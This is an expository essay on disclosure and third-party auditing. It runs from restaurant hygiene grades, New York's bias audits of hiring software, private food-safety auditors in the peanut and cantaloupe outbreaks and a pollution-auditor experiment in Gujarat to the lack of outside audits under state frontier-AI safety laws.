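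This result became one of the best known in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after it appeared. Officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates identified by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019).

### The salmonella outbreak

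Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding for years. When they were designing a randomised trial of grades in the Seattle area, they assumed grades would cut hospital admissions by 20 per cent. But admissions varied so much by chance that the trial could easily miss even an effect that large. To find out why the Los Angeles study had detected one, they collected hospital records going back to 1983, along with the cases of food-borne illness that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced its cards.

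The outbreak seems to have come mainly from a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with salmonella tests, vaccination and HACCP plans, and infections fell across the region for several years. The last part of that decline coincided with the grade cards. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade restaurants, but infections there followed almost the same course.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
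|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's analysis on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, but the analysis still showed admissions falling by roughly a quarter, about the same as it now showed for Los Angeles. The original study had probably measured the end of the outbreak rather than the effect of the cards.

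Jin and Leslie's statistical model also had a flaw. It used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison and assumed that outside Los Angeles these followed the same trend as food-borne illness, when one was rising and the other falling. Once Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the estimated effect was close to zero.

In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, though they found no significant difference from the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties as well. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because the decline had begun in 1994 and covered ten counties,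 and the original model showed the supposed effect at full strength in the first three months of 1998. Jin and Leslie's own figures support this objection. In that quarter, restaurants in Los Angeles spent about 85 per cent of their days without a card because no inspector had yet come to issue one, so the cards are very unlikely to have improved hygiene in Orange County by then.

Grades may still affect health. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and the number jumps whenever there is an outbreak, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. But the main evidence that persuaded other cities to adopt grades no longer supports them.

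### What an A is worth

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and takings, so those findings stand. Whether they matter to a diner depends on how well grades reflect conditions in the kitchen. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions and found that grades failed in two ways. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grades could not help diners choose between them. In New York City, which introduced grades in 2010, the grades varied, but a restaurant's score one year was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. Ho thinks New York's inspection rules were so complicated that inspectors applied them differently.

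Grading also led New York's inspectors to spend more time settling the grades of fairly safe restaurants and less time on the restaurants that posed the greatest risk. Ho found no discernible drop in food-borne illness.

*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft evaluation of the New York scheme, was more favourable. It found that restaurants complied better with food-safety rules after grading began, although their sales hardly changed. Both studies may be right, since average compliance can improve while individual scores remain unreliable. The city also waived fines for restaurants that earned an A, which gave owners a reason to clean up even if customers ignored the grades.

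Inspectors come under pressure when their grades affect a restaurant's income. In 2017, Los Angeles introduced a rule to stop them from nudging scores up to 90, the minimum for an A. Inspectors deduct 2 or 4 points for some faults, depending on how serious they judge the fault to be, and under the new rule a restaurant with more than one 4-point fault loses a further 3. A restaurant with only two such faults scores 89, a B, but if the inspector records one of them as minor, it scores 94 and keeps its A.

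*Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) found that inspectors often did this. They became 46 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule put a letter grade at stake. The inspectors whose scoring shifted most to protect a grade were otherwise stricter, and may have been more reliable at recording faults overall. Removing lenient inspectors would therefore not be enough to solve the county's problem. Publishing the full score would make a single point matter less.

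How people receive a result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a collaboration between researchers, the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco. When Yelp began showing hygiene scores, users' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to others. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. People saw the warning while they were choosing where to eat and could easily pick somewhere else.

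### When a restaurant may leave its grade off the door

Economic theory suggests that display need not be compulsory. If showing a grade costs nothing, the best restaurants will show theirs. Customers will then assume that the others are worse, so the next best will show theirs too, and so on until only the worst have no reason to. Customers could then treat a missing grade as a bad one.

Customers do not seem to reason this way. In the Los Angeles County cities where display was voluntary, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue between restaurants that displayed an A and those that displayed a lower grade or none. They suggested that news coverage had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so diners assumed a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, made public grades optional for restaurants. A later study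 by Jin and four colleagues, described by the American Economic Association, found that many of the best restaurants declined a grade, so a diner who avoided every ungraded restaurant would have missed some of the cleanest kitchens in the county.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, council inspectors give food businesses a hygiene rating from 0 to 5. Businesses have had to display their rating in Wales since 2013 and in Northern Ireland since 2016, but display is voluntary in England. A Welsh business that doesn't display its rating risks a fixed penalty of £200. Food Standards Agency surveys have found that roughly two-thirds of English businesses display their rating where it is visible from outside, compared with about nine in ten in the other two nations. English businesses with a 5 are much more likely to display it than those with low ratings.

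Mandatory display therefore leads more businesses to post low ratings. It is less clear how much it improves hygiene. Top ratings became more common in Wales after 2013, but also in England, where display was voluntary. A 2015 evaluation for the Food Standards Agency found some improvement in hygiene standards after the rating scheme began but could not detect an effect on food-borne illness. The agency publishes ratings on its website whether or not owners display them, so English customers can look up a business that shows no rating in its window.

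### New York's law on hiring software

New York City applied the same approach to AI in Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion, such as a program that picks 500 of 2,000 applicants for interview. It regulates deployers, since its duties fall on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. The developer often arranges the required audit, but the employer must not use the tool without one.

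DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes three duties of an employer that uses an AI hiring tool. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results clearly on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it uses such a tool at least ten business days before using it on them. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, but the employer or the developer may pay for the audit.

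The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The selection rate is the share of applicants whom the tool passed. The auditor calculates both figures for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. The rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. If a tool scores applicants instead of passing or failing them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

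American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates, the city has confirmed that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could post a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination suit.

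### What an impact ratio can hide

An impact ratio below 0.8 does not prove that a tool is unfair, especially if few people applied. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 30 per cent chance of passing, and an employer uses it on 20 men and 20 women. Chance alone will produce a ratio below 0.8 about six times in ten.

Combining data from several employers, which the city's rules allow, reduces this problem but can conceal a real difference. In the example below, two employers use the same tool with different settings and share one audit.

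| Employer | Men passed | Women passed | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| B | 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 700 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 0.86 |

Both employers can post the ratio of 0.86. A woman applying to employer B will see a ratio above 0.8, even though the tool passes women there at two-thirds the rate for men.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the practical difficulties of AI audits, lists other choices that affect the result. The rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from particular periods if the summary discloses this. The summary must also state how many applicants were in no known category. If most people leave the questions about sex and race blank, the ratio describes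 only the few who answered.

A good impact ratio also doesn't show that the tool works. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every group in a large sample. The law does not require audits to cover age or disability, which an applicant might have more reason to worry about.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use the same program to score applicants and have different obligations. A company that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 needs an audit. A company that shows the score to a recruiter, who is supposed to give it no more weight than work experience, does not need one.

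The recruiter may in practice reject almost everyone with a low score. Nobody outside the company can see this, and the company doesn't have to tell the city that it decided the law doesn't apply to it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who decide a system is exempt will at least have to register it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent).

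These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have used it in ways they considered exempt. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer has complied. The results that employers did post are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, perhaps because most tools are fair by this measure, or perhaps because employers with worse figures concluded that the law did not apply to them.

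An employer has a financial reason to reach that conclusion. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year could in theory cost more than half a million dollars. But an employer that posts nothing draws no attention from the city unless somebody complains, so it may never pay a fine. By contrast, RiskTemplate warns its readers that posting a ratio below 0.8 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

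### The State Comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that he called enforcement "ineffective". According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

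The department relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in those two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Few applicants would have called the helpline at all, because most had no way of knowing that software had rejected them. The number of complaints was therefore almost useless as a measure of how well employers behaved.

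When the department did its own review of 32 companies, it identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. A closer look might clear some of the companies, but the two sets of officials had checked the same employers against the same law and reached very different conclusions, much as New York's restaurant inspectors had with kitchens.

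DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to look for violations more actively. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers that their risk had increased. Their duties had not increased, though, and RiskTemplate's April 2026 guide says employers must still have their tools audited and post a summary, but may still ignore the result. More active enforcement would therefore get more summaries posted without making any tool fairer.

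An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on job applicants or workers, and requires them to disclose that they use AI. Unlike New York, Illinois does not require employers to commission or publish an audit. Officials and courts may therefore have less evidence, but they can act against the discrimination itself.

### Who reads the result and who can act on it

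The schemes differ in more than what they publish.

| Scheme | Where people see the result | What they can do | Who can tell that a result is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, compulsory display | At the door, before eating | Eat elsewhere | Customers and inspectors |
| England's hygiene ratings | At the door if the owner chooses, and online | Eat elsewhere | Anyone who looks up the rating |
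| New York's hiring-software audits | On the employer's website | Withdraw, or sue after a rejection | Usually only the employer |

A diner who sees a C can easily eat elsewhere. An applicant who finds a ratio of 0.67 can also apply elsewhere, but may badly need this job, and the next employer may use the same software. In the notice New York requires, employers must explain how to request a different selection process, but they don't have to offer one. Most applicants will never see the ratio at all. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the study of 391 employers, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices and audits. Knowles and Richards had predicted the same for AI documentation in general.

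An impact ratio is also less useful to most job applicants than a restaurant grade is to a diner. The grade describes the kitchen that will cook the diner's meal, while the ratio describes how a tool treated groups of people in the past. A woman who sees a ratio of 0.67 cannot learn from it whether she would have got an interview if she were a man. The ratio is more useful to someone who can examine many decisions together, such as a lawyer, a journalist or an official.

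Such people need the results in one place. Ho recommended that cities publish full restaurant inspection data alongside the letter grades so that others could produce better summaries. Yelp's hygiene alerts depended on San Francisco's inspection data. New York's hiring audits are scattered across individual employers' websites, so it took 155 students to find 18 of them.

Los Angeles also has a record of the restaurants it has inspected, so an inspector who sees an empty window knows that a card should be there. New York has no such record of employers that use hiring software. If employers had to register each screening tool with the city, including any they considered exempt, the department could compare the register with the posted audits and ask about any tool without an audit. It could also check some of the exemptions by examining how recruiters had treated applicants with low scores,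 which no applicant can do.

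## Private food auditors paid by the firms they audit

Unlike restaurant inspectors, who work for the public, many of the people who check food factories work for private companies. In a *third-party audit*, an outside private body checks a producer against a written standard. Under the usual *auditee-pays arrangement*, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, and the firm's customers then rely on the auditor's report.

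### Why retailers began to require audits

A supermarket that sells peanut butter under its own name takes the blame if the factory that made it was dirty. In Britain, the Food Safety Act 1990 gave retailers a legal reason to check their suppliers, because a shop charged with selling unsafe food could escape conviction by proving that it had taken all reasonable precautions. This defence replaced one from 1875 that relied on a written warranty. The large chains sent inspectors to their suppliers, and a factory that supplied ten chains could be inspected ten times. In 1998 the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, published a common standard so that one auditor could check a factory for all the chains.

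American retailers also feared lawsuits. Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third Party Food Safety Audits* (2014) mentions one law firm that had recovered more than $500 million for victims of foodborne illness. It also suggests that private audits may now outnumber government inspections. Lin's *Challenges to Third-Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* adds that retailers want to protect their reputations and that a certificate helps sell food.

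Sharing one audit among many buyers saves money, but the buyers who rely on it do not hire the auditor, and suppliers have little reason to pay for thoroughness. A March 2009 New York Times investigation, reposted by CorpWatch as *US: Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, found that many food companies chose the cheapest audits, which cost as little as $1,000. By comparison, the FDA spent about $8,000 to inspect a plant.

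### A "superior" peanut plant

The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) processed several million pounds of peanuts a month at a plant in Blakely, Georgia. It sold peanut paste to manufacturers such as Kellogg, which used it in crackers and required PCA to be audited every year. For the audit, PCA hired the American Institute of Baking (AIB), which audited more than 10,000 food sites a year. In March 2008 AIB's auditor, Eugene Hatfield, rated the Blakely plant "superior".

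Hatfield had first won PCA's business in 2007 by contacting the plant's managers himself. In 2008 the managers knew in advance that he was coming. Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) quotes a former manager of the plant, who said that staff cleaned it thoroughly only before AIB's annual visit and that it was a mess again within weeks.

Hatfield had less than a day to check everything. According to the New York Times, he asked for more time, and PCA agreed to pay for it, but only in future audits. He confirmed the plant had a system for testing its products but apparently did not ask to see the results. AIB did not require him to test for salmonella, and he did not know that peanuts could easily carry it. A year earlier, peanut butter from a ConAgra plant 70 miles away had caused a salmonella outbreak.

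Hatfield did not see test results that would have changed his report. Private laboratories found salmonella in PCA's products twelve times between June 2007 and September 2008, according to *The Salmonella Outbreak* (2009), the record of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing. The FDA found that in six of those cases PCA had already shipped the food and did no further tests. In others, PCA had the product retested and shipped it after a negative result. After one negative retest, the company's president, Stewart Parnell, told his plant manager to "turn them loose".

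A negative retest proves very little, because salmonella occurs in scattered patches in dry food. Suppose one sample in five from a contaminated batch contains the bacteria. After a first positive result, a second sample will test negative four times out of five. If the company tests two more samples instead of one, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will be negative, so a company that keeps retesting will nearly always get the result it wants. The correct response to a confirmed positive was to destroy the batch and look for the source.

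PCA could also change laboratories. J. Leek Associates found salmonella in PCA's samples six times in 2007 and four times in 2008, after which PCA took its tests elsewhere. The laboratory had no duty to tell anyone except its client. At the hearing its president, Darlene Cowart, supported a rule that laboratories report their results to the FDA. Charles Deibel, who ran another laboratory that PCA used, objected that companies would test less if every positive result went to the government. That is a real danger while testing is voluntary, but a law could require companies to test and laboratories to report.

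The outbreak began in late 2008. Officials recorded 714 illnesses and nine deaths, but more than 20,000 people probably fell ill, since most salmonella cases never reach a laboratory. In 2015 a federal judge sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping contaminated food.

The "superior" rating may have made the outbreak harder to prevent. When reporters asked workers why they had not pursued their concerns about the plant, some cited the audits.

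### What Nestlé's own inspectors found

Nestlé USA considered buying from PCA and sent its own employees to inspect its plants. At Blakely in 2002, they found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, according to Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the investigation, in *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply* (2009). In 2006, Nestlé's inspectors counted at least 50 dead mice in and around PCA's plant in Plainview, Texas, according to Alonso-Zaldivar (2009) in *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak*. Nestlé refused to buy from the company.

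AIB gave the Texas plant a "superior" certificate in 2008. Investigators found salmonella there the following year.

The comparison between the two sets of inspectors is inexact because they visited in different years and a plant can improve. Still, Nestlé's inspectors would have gained nothing by passing a bad supplier, and their employer would have suffered for it. Their audits were also not much more expensive. Food Engineering's *Congressional hearings put food processors in the hot seat* (2009) reports that each Nestlé audit took a full day and cost about $1,800, compared with about $1,000 for AIB's basic audit. Kellogg estimated that its recalls had cost $65–70 million, enough to pay for at least 36,000 audits at Nestlé's price.

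Kellogg's chief executive, David Mackay, told Congress that his company had done everything it could and that PCA had been dishonest. But Kellogg had never asked PCA whether its products had tested positive. According to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009), Mackay also argued that a reliable FDA inspection would be better than having every buyer repeat the same work. Small retailers had even more reason to want one because, as the co-owner of Vitamin Cottage, a natural-food chain that had also sold PCA's peanuts, pointed out, small businesses cannot afford to audit their suppliers.

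PCA's payments to its auditors do not explain everything that went wrong. In April 2008 another firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, audited the Blakely plant for the insurer American International Group, which was considering whether to cover PCA against the cost of a recall. The insurer stood to lose money if the plant was unsafe, yet its auditors found only problems they called minor and gave the plant 91 out of 100. The insurer sold PCA the policy, though NSF later said 91 was a low score by its standards.

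Georgia's state inspectors, who visited in June 2008 on the FDA's behalf, also missed the contamination. They were in the plant the day after it made a contaminated batch, but the FDA had not told them to test for salmonella. Neither they nor the insurer's auditors depended on PCA for work. They failed because they did not look in the right place, and changing who paid them would not have fixed that.

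### Jensen Farms

Jensen Farms grew and packed cantaloupes in Colorado. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how the farm's auditor was chosen. A large retailer gave the farm's distributor, Frontera Produce, a list of about ten acceptable auditors. The farm chose Primus Labs from the list, and Primus subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety, a small Texas firm. Bio Food Safety promised "quality service at an unbelievable price" on its website, according to Food Safety News' *Letter From The Editor*.

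In August 2010 Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, gave the packing house a score of 95 per cent. The farm then cooled its melons in recirculated water treated with chlorine, which kills bacteria. The owners, Eric and Ryan Jensen, asked Walzel how they could improve. By their account, he said the cooler was a potential source of contamination and they should consider other equipment. Walzel later said he could not remember whether he had given any advice. The brothers bought a machine that had been used to wash potatoes, and stopped adding chlorine.

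Another Bio Food Safety auditor, James DiIorio, spent about four hours at the packing house on 25 July 2011. He wrote on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution. He also recorded three major deficiencies, including no hot water for washing hands. He gave the packing house a score of 96 per cent and a "superior" rating, and deducted nothing for the untreated water.

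Reports of illness began on 29 August. The cause was *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to old people and pregnant women. FDA officials visited the packing house unannounced on 10 September and found *Listeria* in 13 of their 39 samples. They later named the hard-to-clean potato machine and the untreated water as probable causes. At least 33 people died. No state or federal official had inspected the packing house before the outbreak.

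Passing a Primus audit did little to set a firm apart. Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and between 97.5 and 98.7 per cent of them ended in a pass in each year from 2008 to 2010. Suppose that 5 of every 100 packing houses are dangerous and 98 pass. Even if both of those that fail are dangerous, so are 3 of the 98 that pass. A pass would then lower a buyer's estimate of the risk from 5 per cent to about 3 per cent at best. Most farms may deserve to pass, particularly if they clean up before the auditor arrives, but even then a buyer learns little from a pass about conditions on an ordinary working day.

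### The auditors' defence

Both auditing companies answered that their auditors had checked what clients hired them to check. Walzel told the House committee's staff that Primus's rules allowed deductions only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had published draft guidance on melons in 2009, but it had no specific regulations on packing cantaloupes. Walzel said that "guidelines are opinions" and that the agency should have banned unsanitised melons if it thought they were dangerous. Primus's president, Robert Stovicek, said his company measured clients against the industry's current baseline and lacked the expertise to decide which better practices the industry should adopt.

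AIB's president, James Munyon, said that Hatfield was a qualified auditor with 30 years in the food industry, and that NSF's auditors had given a similar score. Both reports also mentioned mould, maintenance problems and a risk of cross-contamination. Munyon accused critics of misusing an email in which Hatfield wrote to PCA's plant manager, "You lucky guy". Stupak had told Congress that this email arranged the visit that led to the "superior" rating. The dates support Munyon. Hatfield sent the email in December 2008, nine months after that rating, and the audit he was arranging never took place.

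The auditors are right that their powers are limited. As the law firm Marler Clark notes, an auditor, unlike a government inspector, has no legal authority to demand records, hold back products or close a plant. It would also be unfair to accuse DiIorio of hiding the untreated water, since he described it on the front page of his report. Any buyer who read the report and knew the FDA's guidance could have refused the melons. But Frontera's executives could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

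The defence is flawed because buyers relied on the grade, and the auditors knew it. A retailer who sees "superior" and 96 per cent will reasonably conclude that the melons are safe to sell, and will not guess that the score doesn't cover the step that removes bacteria. If Primus checked only for compliance with the legal minimum, "meets federal regulations" would have been an honest rating.

The House committee's members also objected, in a letter to the FDA, that the farm had ample notice of a short audit and did not have to correct the faults the auditor found (summarised in Carvajal 2012, *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits*). Primus did not report its findings to any public official, even when a plant was so bad that the auditor stopped the audit at once.

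### Who might check the auditors

*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) gives the standard analysis of the auditee-pays problem. Suppliers want the cheapest certificate that their customers will accept, and auditors compete for the suppliers' business, so an auditor can gain by looking less closely or understating the risks it finds. David Acheson, a former head of food safety at the FDA, said in KUNC's *Little Accountability In Food Safety Audits* that if he gave a company a failing grade, "there's no way they're going to invite me back next year".

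Lytton and McAllister point out that people in the auditing industry know about this conflict, and that private and public bodies have developed ways to limit it. One is accreditation, in which a specialist body examines an auditing company's training, procedures and sample reports before approving it. This should exclude the least competent auditors. An auditor told KUNC that two of the contractors' customers had offered him work after seeing only his résumé. But auditing companies normally pay the bodies that accredit them, so the accreditors have the same conflict of interest. Dan Flynn, the editor of Food Safety News, would rather certify individual auditors, who could then resign and keep their credentials if an employer pressed them to overlook a problem.

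Buyers can also supervise the auditors. After the peanut outbreak, Costco told its suppliers to stop using AIB, and Kellogg began auditing suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself. A buyer can insist on unannounced visits, choose the auditor, or ask for laboratory results, but it needs someone on staff who can understand the report. A study by Douglas Powell and colleagues, which Doering summarises, reached the same conclusion after reviewing several outbreaks at plants that had passed their audits, and recommended that buyers also test for bacteria. A corner shop cannot do all this, and even a large company that can may prefer not to learn about a problem with a cheap supplier.

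Legal liability would give auditors a financial reason to be strict. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200 a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. Failing the client would cost the auditor $2,000. If passing it creates a one in 1,000 chance of an outbreak that costs the auditor $1 million in damages, the expected loss is only $1,000, so the auditor is better off passing the client. Damages of $3 million would raise the expected loss to $3,000 and make failing the client the better choice.

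American courts do not readily make food auditors pay damages to people harmed by food they audited, because those people have no contract with the auditor. Bill Marler's *Liability of Private Outside Food Safety Auditors for Injuries to Consumers* discusses a 2001 federal appeals court ruling that accountants who had checked a law firm's bills for one of its clients owed the firm no duty of care. Marler, a lawyer for victims of food poisoning, thinks courts might treat food audits differently, since their purpose is to protect the people who eat the food. Lytton's 2019 article *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* argues for such liability.

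The Jensen brothers, who pleaded guilty to criminal charges over the melons, sued Primus for negligence. But winning a claim is of limited use if the auditor cannot pay, and Bio Food Safety filed for bankruptcy a year after its visit to the farm.

Governments can also supervise private auditors. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, advises agencies to match the strictness of a private auditing programme to the danger involved, give officials and the public suitable access to information, and commit to overseeing the auditors. An agency that uses private auditors to save money may be tempted to spend too little on overseeing them.

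### The certification scheme of 2011

Congress tried public supervision of auditors in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which required the FDA to set up a voluntary scheme for auditors of foreign food producers. Under its 2015 rules, the agency recognises accreditation bodies, which approve the auditors. An approved auditor must visit without announcing the exact day and must immediately tell the FDA of any condition it finds that could seriously endanger public health. Both requirements address faults in the audits of PCA and Jensen Farms.

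Under the scheme, firms still pay their own auditors. The rules, as published on FindLaw, require auditors to have a written programme to protect against conflicts of interest. Auditors may accept fees from the firms they audit only after completing the report or issuing the certificate, whichever is later (LegalFix, *Section 1.657*). This stops a firm from paying in advance for a certificate, but the firm can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

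*The Battle between Public and Private Food Safety Standards*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls the reach of these certificates relatively limited. Importers can use them to qualify for a programme that gives their food faster entry to the United States, and the FDA can demand one for a food it considers risky. Few auditors and importers have joined. Importers must pay an annual fee for the modest reward of faster entry, and foreign producers must hire an auditor who has a duty to report them to the FDA. The food industry strongly resisted a similar duty when the agency suggested it before the 2011 law. A producer that only needs to satisfy a supermarket can avoid the risk of being reported by buying an ordinary private audit.

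The scheme also leaves out auditors of American producers, so it would not have covered the audits of PCA or Jensen Farms even if it had existed in 2008.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether paying auditors differently makes them more honest comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

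The rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

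- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

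The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements.

| Readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Auditors reported | Colleges measured | Falsely reported as within the limit |
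|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditors | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| Plants under the new system | 67% | 62% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of all readings as compliant, so they hid about two-thirds of the violations. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. A result in that range spared the plant a penalty without looking suspiciously low.

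The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them than at the plants that hired them directly. The improvement therefore came largely from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

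The improvement was concentrated in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which rarely cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it when pollution was slightly over the limit, but usually did one or the other when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The owners of the worst plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system also increased the estimated effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme values.

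Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses for accuracy began, which hints that the bonuses mattered, but other things could have changed then too. The researchers think the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep getting work, and if nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

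The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Two years is also a short time, and the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

A food regulator or a group of retailers could copy Gujarat's design by collecting fees from suppliers, assigning the auditors and sending a second team to some of the plants. It would probably work less well for food. Two measurements of the same chimney should be similar, but two inspectors may honestly disagree about how clean a packing house is, and its condition may change between their visits. Gujarat's auditors also reported to an agency that could shut a plant, whereas food auditors usually report to their client and its customers.

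Random assignment and better pay would not have made DiIorio deduct points for untreated wash water, because Primus's rules did not allow it. A second auditor using the same checklist would have confirmed his score. Gujarat's auditors already had a legal limit for each pollutant, and the reform gave them a reason to report their readings honestly. Somebody would have had to write a rule against untreated wash water before the same reform could work for cantaloupe audits.

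## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

American states have let the largest AI developers write their own safety rules, and so far only Illinois has required outside auditors to check whether developers follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. Like a meat plant's HACCP plan, the framework is a safety plan written by the company. But federal inspectors read the meat plant's records and check its thermometers, while neither state requires anyone outside the AI company to check whether it follows its framework.

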